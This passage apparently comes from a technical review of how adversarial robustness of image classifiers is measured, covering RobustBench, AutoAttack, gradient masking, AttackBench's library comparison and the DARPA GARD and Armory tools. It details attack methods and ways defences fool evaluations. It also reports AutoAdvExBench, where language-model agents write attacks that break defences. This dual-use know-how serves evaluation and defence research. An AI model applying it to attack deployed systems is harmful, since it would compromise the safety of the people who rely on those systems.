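|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
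| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The networks ranked first and third come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measures how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of synthetic training data. They trained the leading network on 300 million extra synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues is now 79th.

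MeanSparse, the second-ranked entry, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. It adds a component to a trained network that suppresses small variations of the internal signals around their average, which also flattens the gradient there. RobustBench gives a lower accuracy from a version of APGD that replaces this component on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding. RobustBench ranks entries by their lowest known accuracy, so the network without MeanSparse comes first. Bunzel used only the AutoAttack column and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

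The same thing happened in three cases, the last of which is in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table:

| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

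Each time, AutoAttack showed an improvement of one or two points, but the adaptive attack showed there was none. The table has a column that flags unreliable AutoAttack results, but it does not flag MeanSparse.

A defence called Stable Neural ODE lost more. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the attacker also tried adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. That network alone has 66.56%, so the defence apparently made it less robust. K-winners-take-all has dropped again, from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because of a Square Attack run with 30 restarts.

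For the other 94 models, the lowest known accuracy is within half a point of the AutoAttack result. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the table. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had tried an adaptive attack on all 94. One outside attack, MALT, lowered two of the CIFAR-100 results by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

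### Adaptive attacks and the case against a fixed test

An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. A month before Croce and Hein's paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used such attacks to break thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of those defences had tried adaptive evaluations themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

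If they are right, a fixed set of attacks will always miss something. RobustBench's maintainers accept much of this. They call adaptive evaluations valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardize. They argue that a benchmark can produce accurate estimates without them as long as it restricts which models it accepts, and they invite researchers to send in better attacks on the models already listed. The MeanSparse corrections show that the restrictions don't catch everything and that the invitation works.

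Defences are easier to compare under one standard test than under custom tests run by different people. But developers who know the test in advance can tune their defences to it, even unintentionally.

### A defence with 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, came across a simple way to defeat AutoAttack. They put a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples. They used a learning rate of about one millionth and trained for at most one epoch, whereas serious adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens.

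The result looked extremely robust. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, and APGD and FAB did little better. Yet an attacker who used a substitute gradient could break the models almost every time. This is gradient masking, but an evaluator would have no reason to suspect it from the design, because every component is differentiable and the denoiser has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. The effect appeared in every attempt on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

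AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch models like these, and it was partly effective against them. Boytsov and colleagues combined three of the models into an ensemble that uses a randomly chosen one for each query. Square Attack keeps a change if the scores get worse, but in a random ensemble they may get worse only because a different network handled the query. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points above the leader of RobustBench's table, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

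RobustBench would reject the ensemble because its output is random. That protects the ranking, but not people who run AutoAttack on their own. When AutoAttack detects a random model, it prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss and suggests a special version of the attack. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it is weakest against random defences that also mask their gradients. A model can also become random by accident if a researcher leaves a PyTorch network with dropout in training mode, because dropout switches off a random selection of the network's signals on each pass.

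The single, non-random models seem to satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules. The benchmark would have to rely on Square Attack or an outsider's adaptive attack for these models.

### Purification: wrong gradients and too few draws

Diffusion-based purification defences, such as the well-known DiffPure, try to clean an image before it is classified. They add random noise to the image, then remove it over dozens of steps with a diffusion model. This is a network trained to generate pictures by removing noise. The attacker's changes are meant to disappear along with the added noise.

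*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails on such a defence: gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the noise makes every pass different. Most evaluations therefore used an approximate gradient that bypassed the purification. DiffPure's own evaluation did compute a gradient through the whole process, using the adjoint method, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that this method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

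Later evaluations computed the exact gradient. This ordinarily requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step for the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few and recalculates the rest when needed, which takes longer but fits in memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing, averaged the gradients over random draws, and found DiffPure and GDMP, a similar defence, less robust than their designers had claimed. In *ADBM* (2024), a similar attack with many PGD iterations left DiffPure with 41% to 46% robust accuracy, depending on the sampling method and number of denoising steps.

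In 2025, Kassis and co-workers found that earlier results for purification were inflated by faulty gradients and by testing each image on a single random draw, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing. With both errors corrected, purification's robustness collapsed.

The number of draws matters because a random defence can classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose it classifies an altered image correctly in 80% of draws. A test with one draw will probably record the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. By Talluri's account, the corrected attack also defeated majority voting, in which the defence classifies the image many times and returns the most common answer. Voting would nearly always be right at 80%, but it would fail if better gradients brought the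 share of correct draws below the share for some wrong class, because it would then produce the wrong answer more consistently.

RobustBench bans random outputs, which excludes these defences, so its ranking contains no misleading figures for them. But purification results under AutoAttack that are reported elsewhere are not comparable with the figures in that ranking.

### A cheaper protocol with similar conclusions

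AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for studies of hundreds of models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including robustness to attack. To measure robustness, they ran FGSM and PGD and divided the geometric mean of the two accuracies by clean accuracy. They report that a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

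Those conclusions are mostly about groups of models, such as the expected finding that adversarial training increases robustness and reduces clean accuracy. Such a comparison can still be correct with a weak attack if the attack overestimates both groups' robustness by similar amounts. The two measures can disagree on individual models. A model that keeps 50% accuracy under FGSM and 2% under PGD has a geometric mean of 10%. Another that keeps 20% and 4% has a mean of 8.9%, although it withstands the stronger attack better. Dividing by clean accuracy can also reverse a ranking, because 33% robust accuracy with 60% clean accuracy gives a higher ratio (55%) than 36% with 80% (45%).

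Hesse and colleagues themselves warn that different protocols may lead to different conclusions. Their finding that larger training sets make transformers less robust to attack is surprising enough to be worth checking with AutoAttack.

### Can language-model agents write adaptive attacks?

One argument for a fixed attack is that expert labour is expensive. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take over that work. An agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with the defence's code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The score is easy to check because the evaluator only needs to run the defence on those images.

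The team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 defences with public code. They spent a few hours on each and got only 46 to run. More than three quarters of the defences could not easily be run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some papers had several versions of their code, which brought the total to 51 implementations. The team added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be short and clear.

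In the first version, from March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real code broke 21% of it and 54% of the course exercises. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* has higher scores:

| Attacker | Course defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
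| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was barely better than its predecessor on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty evidently came from untidy research code. The language models may have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training, although Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its success. They also caution that breaking a defence on the benchmark doesn't prove that its best version is broken, because they may have run it with poor settings.

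Language models have improved a great deal since the 37% result in 2025, so it is a low estimate of what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes that any new defence should at least have to withstand such agents. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack as the same kind of minimum test, but an agent, unlike AutoAttack, can change its attack after reading the defence's code.

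## AttackBench: the same attacks from different libraries compared

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, compares implementations of the same attack, as Carlini had done for DeepSec's FGSM, but on a larger scale. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attack inventors' own code. Implementations of the same attack often differ by a few points on its 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than 50. Many of the large gaps seem to come from default settings and the rules of the test, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a library's code is faulty.

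### Nine models and 2,000 passes

Cinà and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 models on all 10,000 test images and four ImageNet models (one undefended and three adversarially trained) on 5,000 images. The last three columns below give the approximate budget at which the attacks together make the model misclassify every CIFAR-10 image. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

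| Model | Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 94.8% | 0.014 | 0.5 | 7 |
| C2 | Certified defence | 39.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C3 | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 89.9% | 0.004 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| C4 | k-winners-take-all | 65.5% | 0.35 | 10 | 200 |
| C5 | Adversarial training with generated images | 92.4% | 0.25 | 3 | 40 |

C3 breaks at smaller changes than the undefended network, which turns out to matter for the comparison of libraries.

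AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which it counts with a wrapper around the model. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change it has seen, so a library isn't scored lower for returning only its last image.

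An ordinary gradient attack can run 1,000 iterations in 2,000 passes. AttackBench looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, but PGD works at one fixed ε, so the benchmark divides PGD's passes among runs at up to ten values of ε per image. The search starts at 1/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1, then doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found a value that fails and a larger one that works, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them.

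Each PGD run gets about 100 iterations under this scheme. Cinà and colleagues otherwise used the libraries' default settings, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose usual default of 10,000 steps was too many. Running PGD from Torchattacks with its default ten iterations and getting back only the last image gives a weaker attack than the one AttackBench scored.

### The optimality score

To score an attack, AttackBench compares it with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. For each image, it takes the smallest successful change found by any of them. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against ε for an imaginary best attack, written a*. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy ρ and reaches zero at some budget ε₀. If A is the area under the real attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best attack's curve, the optimality of the attack on that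 model is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2, so the rectangle ρε₀ has an area of 1.8. If the attack's area is 0.9 and the best attack's is 0.6, then

$$\xi = \frac{1.8-0.9}{1.8-0.6} = 0.75.$$

An attack scores 1 if it always matches the best known result and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. An attack's global optimality is its average score over all the models for a dataset. Both scores appear below as percentages.

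In the example, the attack's curve has an average height of 0.9/2, or 45%, and the best attack's curve averages 30%. The attack therefore overstates robust accuracy by 15 points on average, not 25, even though its score is 75%. The gap is larger at some budgets and smaller at others. A researcher who tests only at ε = 8/255 needs the height of the curve at that budget, which the score doesn't give.

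The score also depends heavily on ε₀, which a single image can determine. Suppose both curves are almost at zero by ε = 2, but one image stays correctly classified until ε = 4. The areas barely change, but the rectangle doubles to 3.6, and the score rises from 0.75 to 2.7/3.0, or 0.90. Comparisons between libraries on the same model are therefore safer than comparisons between models.

### ℓ∞ PGD from five libraries

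The appendix to AttackBench gives results for PGD from every library except CleverHans. These are the ℓ∞ scores, with averages calculated from the five columns:

| Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 89.4 |
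| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 |
| ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 88.2 |

The averages are five points apart. The highest-ranked ℓ∞ attack, a version of APGD that targets each wrong class in turn, scored 97.6. The choice of library therefore mattered about as much here as the choice between a good version of PGD and that top attack.

On model C3, two libraries score about 97 and the other three about 85, but on C2 all five score between 93.4 and 95.0. A coding fault in those three seems an unlikely explanation for the gap on C3, since they have the highest scores on C2 and C5.

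Step size is a much better explanation. ART's default step is 0.1 and Torchattacks' is 2/255 (about 0.008), whatever the value of ε. On C3, the attack succeeds on every image by the time ε reaches about 0.004. Both steps are so long at that budget that the attack reaches only the edges of the allowed range, and the two scores are almost the same, at 85.3 and 85.1. Foolbox sets its step to ε/30, so it can still make fine adjustments.

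C1's results also fit this explanation. Its images withstand changes of up to about 0.014, so Torchattacks' step is sometimes short enough to stop between the edges, while ART's never is. Torchattacks scores 88.6 on C1 and ART scores 77.4. On C2 and C5, many images need much larger changes, so the fixed steps are no longer too long and the gap disappears.

The order reverses on C4, the k-winners-take-all network, where ART scores highest and Foolbox lowest. C4 has a bumpy loss and noisy gradients, which can favour long steps. ART's large default step size therefore helps on this network, although it hurts on a fragile one. Setting the step size to suit the budget would probably remove most of these differences.

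Two versions of nearly the same algorithm within one library can differ as much as versions from different libraries. Foolbox's basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, scored higher than Foolbox's PGD on all five models, averaging 94.7 against 91.2.

### ℓ2 PGD

The differences are much larger for ℓ2:

| Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 |
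| ART | 96.1 | 63.9 | 86.6 | 72.3 | 93.3 |
| Foolbox | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
| DeepRobust | 51.4 | 62.7 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial Library | 78.5 | 19.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 29.4 |

Step size may again explain part of the spread in scores. On C3, the relevant budgets only go up to about 0.12, but Torchattacks uses a default step of 0.2. Torchattacks scores about ten points below Foolbox and ART there.

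Adversarial Library has the best ℓ∞ PGD in the benchmark and the worst ℓ2 PGD on C2 and C5. Its ℓ2 PGD scored 29.4 on C5, where even single-step FGSM scored about 36 in four other libraries. The published description of Adversarial Library offers PGD only for ℓ∞, so its ℓ2 scores may come from running the ℓ∞ attack and measuring the result in ℓ2. This would explain the low scores, because an ℓ∞ attack spreads its perturbation over every value of the image, and shifting all 3,072 values by 0.05 gives a change of ℓ2 length 2.8. On C5, a good ℓ2 attack breaks nearly every image within that distance. If so, the 29.4 gives no reason to distrust the library's code.

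### Attacks that fail and still score well

DeepRobust's row in the ℓ2 table also has a score that doesn't match the published formula. On C5, its PGD had a success rate of 9.5% with no limit on the size of the change. That figure includes the 7.6% of images that the model gets wrong without an attack, so the attack itself caused errors on about 2% of images. By the formula, its score should be close to zero, but the appendix lists 67.6.

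Other entries show the same thing more clearly. Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on C5, and its success rate was exactly the model's clean error. It did nothing, and the listed ℓ2 score is 70.9. On C4, Torchattacks' copy of FAB and the original code used the same average number of passes:

| ℓ2 FAB on C4 | Success rate without a limit | Listed optimality |
|---|---|---|
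| Original code | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Torchattacks | 34.6% | 50.0 |

The model already misclassifies 34.5% of unaltered images, so the Torchattacks version caused almost no new errors, yet it got the much higher score. The calculation behind these tables evidently doesn't follow the formula for images on which an attack fails. Optimality scores are therefore unreliable for attacks with low success rates, and it helps to check the success rate first. The ℓ∞ PGD comparison isn't affected, because all five libraries succeeded on at least 99% of images for every model.

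In a separate ℓ∞ test with one image at a time, Cinà and colleagues list Torchattacks' APGD at 98.5, the same as the Adversarial Library and original versions, so it isn't simply broken either. The benchmark ran CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, and something about the batches, or how the benchmark's wrapper handled them, stopped the attack after its first pass.

### The fall from 90.9 to 26

AttackBench reports that, for ℓ1 APGD attacks on CIFAR-10, global optimality falls from 90.9% with the original implementation to 26% with ART's. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART makes five random starts by default, while the original and Adversarial Library make one. They suggest that the extra runs use up the passes at one ε, so the search ends before it tries smaller values of ε.

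The scores for each model show that this isn't quite a comparison of like with like. The 90.9 is the average for APGD-ℓ1, a specialised attack that Croce and Hein published in 2021, a year after the original APGD:

| Model | APGD-ℓ1, original code | APGD, Adversarial Library | APGD, ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 96 | 93 | 12 |
| C2 | 83 | 59 | 33 |
| C3 | 89 | 72 | 42 |
| C4 | 91 | 84 | 37 |
| C5 | 97 | 96 | 3 |
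| Average | 90.9 | about 81 | 25.6 |

Plain APGD from Adversarial Library is a closer match for ART's version. It averages about 81, which still leaves a large gap of 55 points, down from 65.

The specialised version exists because, for a given ℓ1 length, the step that raises the loss fastest changes only the value with the largest gradient. An attack that uses this step alters one value per iteration, and much of the step may be lost because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. APGD-ℓ1 instead changes the values with the largest gradients together, each as far as its range permits, until it has used the full length of the step.

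### Do restarts explain it?

An ℓ∞ example illustrates the mechanism that Cinà and colleagues describe. Suppose an image has adversarial examples only at budgets of 12/255 and above, and that the attack always finds one when it exists. The search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure. With one run of 100 iterations per budget, the failures at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 use 800 passes. The attack then succeeds at 16/255 and has up to 1,200 passes left to narrow the search towards 12/255. With five runs of 100 iterations, each failed budget uses 1,000 passes, so the 2,000-pass limit stops the search after 2/255 and the benchmark records no adversarial example. Shorter runs would let the search get further, but each run would be weaker.

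If this is what held ART back, its scores should be worst on models where the search has to climb, and good where it starts near or above the answer. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, that is roughly what happened:

| ART's APGD | C1 | C3 | C2 | C4 | C5 | Average | Original code, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 93.2 | 92.6 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
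| ℓ1 | 12 | 42 | 33 | 37 | 3 | 25.6 | 90.9 (APGD-ℓ1) |

ART's version is within a few points of the original for ℓ2 on the two fragile models, C1 and C3. It falls far behind on the other three, where many images need budgets above the starting value.

ART's version also uses more passes per step. For ℓ∞, it averaged 1,037 forward and 504 backward passes, or about two forward passes per gradient, while the original averaged 775 and 755. At two forward passes per gradient, 2,000 total passes allow only about 667 gradients, compared with 1,000 at one forward pass per gradient.

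The ℓ1 row doesn't fit the pattern. On the undefended network, the ℓ1 search starts at 10, and every image has an adversarial example within about 7. The search should therefore succeed at once and work downwards, as it does for ℓ2, where it starts at 1 and every image has an adversarial example within 0.5. With the same five restarts, ART got 95.8 for ℓ2 but only 12 for ℓ1, so restarts can't fully explain the difference.

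Two other results support this. ART's ℓ1 APGD used 1,176 passes on average, so at least two fifths of its attacks must have stopped before the limit of 2,000. It also scored lower than simpler attacks in the same library. On C3, ART's ordinary PGD scored 69 and its APGD scored 42, with both attacks succeeding on every image. Averaged over all five models, single-step FGSM scored 28, slightly above APGD's 25.6.

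The restart explanation is convincing for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but incomplete for ℓ1. The most likely additional cause is how ART takes or projects an ℓ1 step, which could be a bug or just a poor method for this norm. Running ART's attack with a single restart would show how much of the gap remains.

A short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), repeats the fall from 90.9% to 26% and credits the higher score to Adversarial Library, but omits that the comparison applies to ℓ1 attacks. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, ART's APGD had an average score of 77.5, and restarts account for at least some of the shortfall. A reader of the follow-up could easily conclude that the ℓ∞ version is as weak as the ℓ1 version.

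### The loss function on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the original APGD code did badly and Adversarial Library's version did well:

| APGD on ImageNet | Original code | Adversarial Library | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 59.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 39.1 | 97.0 | 57.9 |

Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while Adversarial Library defaults to DLR, which doesn't depend on the scale of a model's logits. The choice of loss can make this much difference on an individual model, as it did for several defences that AutoAttack broke.

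But the loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, the same two programs differed in the same way, and the original scored slightly higher, 92.9 against 90.8 for ℓ2 and 97.5 against 96.2 for ℓ∞. The four ImageNet models are ordinary networks, one undefended and three adversarially trained, and nothing suggests that their logits are unusually large. In Croce and Hein's tests, the same change of loss lowered robust accuracy by only about five points on average. The two programs differ in more than their loss, so only running one program with both losses could show how much of the gap the loss explains.

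The Torchattacks documentation, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, lists another combination of APGD defaults, with cross-entropy loss, one start and ten steps. If a paper reports "APGD with default settings", the attack could therefore have used one start or five, and either of two losses.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a different optimizer from the original, and AttackBench gives the first evidence of how much this might weaken the attack. The table shows ℓ2 scores on the two models where all five libraries succeeded on more than 99% of images, and success rates on C5, the most accurate defended model.

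| Library | C1, optimality | C3, optimality | C5, success rate without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 96.0 | 81.3 | 99.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 77.0 | 100% |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.2 | 99.2% |
| ART | 84.8 | 88.6 | 61.2% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 44.8 | 72.9% |

ART is about 11 points behind the leaders on C1 and second on C3. On C5, its attack left more than a third of the images unbroken. Because the size of the change was unlimited, these were failures of the search.

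Cinà and colleagues found that some versions of this attack and of FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes instead of one. ART's counts on C1 fit this, with 475 forward passes and 1,524 backward passes, where CleverHans used 1,000 of each. ART's attack therefore had less than half as many predictions before it reached the limit. With a larger limit it might catch up, so the new optimizer isn't necessarily the cause of its weaker result.

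For Torchattacks, the limit can't be the problem. Its attack used about 400 of the 2,000 passes on C1 and stopped.

### Crashes and missing features

Cinà and colleagues also found errors that stop an attack from running. The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack, a minimum-norm method that starts from an image the model already gets wrong, crashes if it can't find such an image for every input in the batch. DeepFool in Torchattacks fails with an index error if a label equals the number of classes. In Foolbox, the ℓ0 version of the minimum-norm attack FMN, which tries to alter as few values as possible, crashes during projection. These errors can't inflate a published robustness figure, because the researcher gets no figure when the attack crashes.

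Only Adversarial Library lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. This has no effect when every image is tested at the same ε. But a search for the smallest adversarial change soon needs a different ε for each image, and the other libraries have to process images with different ε values separately. That is probably why ℓ∞ PGD on the undefended network took about three times as long in the other four libraries, although the number of passes was nearly the same.

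### Restarts at a fixed budget

Restarts hurt an attack's results in AttackBench, but they help when robust accuracy is measured at one ε, as it is in most papers. If the image that breaks at 12/255 is tested at 16/255, the attack doesn't have to search for the smallest ε that works. It spends all its passes at 16/255, and five starts give it five chances to find an adversarial example. ART's default of five starts, which AttackBench penalises, is therefore a sensible choice for this kind of test.

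A shared limit on passes is still reasonable. Without one, an attack could rank higher just by running longer, and earlier comparisons had often given attacks unequal amounts of computation. But the limit means that AttackBench measures how well an attack, with its default settings, finds small changes within 2,000 passes. A different attack may do best for a researcher who has more computing time or needs the answer at only one perturbation budget.

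AttackBench's developers also have a stake in its ranking. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed wrote Adversarial Library, which holds many of the top places, and helped design DDN, the leading ℓ2 attack. Antonio Emanuele Cinà, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio helped design σ-zero, the leading ℓ0 attack. There is no sign that they favoured their own work. Attacks by Croce and Hein lead the ℓ∞ ranking, and the tables include the very poor ℓ2 result for Adversarial Library's PGD. But the developers knew their own code best, and a mismatch like the one in batch handling is easier to overlook in someone else's library.

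On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor write that the errors they found could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the field, because faulty attacks may have inflated published results. That is possible, but AttackBench compares attacks and doesn't repeat the evaluations in published papers. To show that a particular published result is too high, someone would have to run a stronger attack on the same model at the same ε.

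*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, is a later rewrite of the benchmark as a software package that lets researchers load an attack from a chosen library and run it on their own model. It includes the versions of APGD from ART, Torchattacks, Adversarial Library and the original code. The package is still incomplete. For example, DeepRobust's version of DeepFool doesn't work in it yet.

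Researchers can compare two libraries on a model of their own without optimality scores. They can run both attacks with the same ε, norm and images and, as with restarts, count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. None of the 102 implementations averaged 100% optimality, so for each one, another attack found a smaller change on some images.

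## Armory and HEART: the toolbox in US defence testing

The US Department of Defense has two testing tools built on ART. Armory came out of a DARPA research programme, and HEART belongs to the Pentagon's current collection of software for testing AI systems. With either tool, a tester can rerun someone else's attack with the same settings, which makes results easier to check but doesn't make the attack stronger.

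### GARD and its partners

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme aimed to explain why machine-learning systems are vulnerable and to produce defences against broad categories of attack, since most existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA also criticizes the usual tests of robustness in *GARD* for relying on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) repeated the criticism in its own *GARD* (2022).

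GARD instead tested defences in scenarios. Each scenario describes a system, what an attacker wants from it and what the attacker can change. In one, a classifier sorts satellite images while a human operator watches casually or not at all, so the attacker's changes only have to go unnoticed at a quick glance.

DARPA (2021) released the programme's tools to the public and named five partners. Two Six Technologies developed Armory, the software that runs the scenarios. IBM contributed ART, which DARPA wanted to make a standard for the field. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, produced datasets and scenarios. Google Research wrote a collection of deliberately broken defences for researchers to practise attacking. DARPA credits the University of Chicago with a share of the joint work but not with a separate product.

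### What a scenario file fixes

Armory runs each test from a configuration file. It opens a container (a self-contained software environment), loads the data and the model, runs the attack and saves the results. According to Armory's documentation, all its attacks and defences are subclasses of ART's, so they extend ART's code and accept the same commands. A tester can therefore swap one attack for another by editing a few lines of the file.

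One scenario tests a program that follows a single pedestrian through a video. The videos come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and every frame contains a green screen on which the attacker can display a pattern. Armory's file for the undefended tracker has these settings:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The development set of 20 videos |
| Model | GoTurn, a tracker, with a named file of trained weights |
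| Attack | White-box search for a pattern, 100 steps of 0.02 |
| Defence | None |
| Metrics | Mean overlap, success rate and number of changed values |

The overlap score is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size each share half their area with the other, the score is one third. The file sets no ε because the green screen limits the attacker instead. The pattern can have any colours but must stay the same throughout the video.

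The attack cut mean overlap on these videos from 0.55 to 0.14, according to Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. With video compression as a defence, mean overlap fell from 0.57 to 0.19. On a separate test set, compression raised mean overlap under attack only from 0.15 to 0.17 and lowered it without an attack from 0.52 to 0.45.

The file alone doesn't guarantee the same result, because it names the container and the outside code for GoTurn without giving a version of either. An older table in Armory's *Scenarios*, made with version 0.14.2, lists a clean score of 0.59 on the test data, where version 0.15.4 gave 0.52. Neither score involved an attack, so the data, the model or the scoring must have changed. Armory's tables state the version for this reason, and anyone who cites them should too. A new version can also change the attacks. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*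 records an update that moved Armory to ART 1.14.0.

### What the evaluator still has to decide

Most importantly, the evaluator has to supply the defence and an attack adapted to it. Nobody can write such an attack into a standard file before the defence exists, although the early scenario guide promises adaptive attacks. Armory's tutorials show three ways to build one: targeting each wrong class in turn, averaging the gradient over 100 random draws of a randomized defence, or attacking a copy of the model without the rounding step that blocks its gradient.

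Some scenarios also leave the perturbation budget open. Under the guide, evaluators of the satellite classifier judge for themselves how large a change would escape notice, so two teams could follow the scenario faithfully and test at different budgets. The speech recognition scenario is stricter, requiring a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which means the speech must have more than 100 times the power of the added noise.

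A fixed number of steps can also be too small. One CIFAR-10 file in Armory's repository runs ART's PGD for two steps of 0.007 at ε = 0.031, on ten images, against a network trained for a single epoch. Two steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.014, less than half the budget. The developers use this file to check that the software runs, but its description reads "Baseline cifar10 image classification". Someone who used it as a baseline would get a repeatable result that is nearly worthless as a measure of robustness.

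Armory's speech results show how much the number of iterations can matter. The attacker tries to make the system transcribe a chosen phrase by adding sound that should be imperceptible to listeners. On 320 recordings, the word error rate was 63% with a limit of 100 iterations, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400. These rates apparently count errors against the attacker's phrase, so a lower rate means a more successful attack, and a test fixed at 100 iterations would have badly underestimated what the attacker could do. A footnote says that the rates for targeted PGD, in the same table, use the true transcript instead.

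### Baseline results and the choice of attack

The published tables cover the programme's baseline models and simple defences such as compression, not the new defences that GARD's research teams developed. They still support DARPA's complaint about defences that work only against particular attacks. On 100 video clips of human actions, an attack that makes small changes to the frames reduced accuracy from 92% to 0%. Video compression raised it to 81% at ε = 0.004, but only to 23% at ε = 0.015. Against PGD confined to a patch covering a tenth of the picture, accuracy was 1% with compression and 2% without.

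Attacks using the same patch can also differ greatly in strength. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* compares two attacks on object detectors, both of which place a patterned patch in simulated overhead images. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. Each row covers 20 images.

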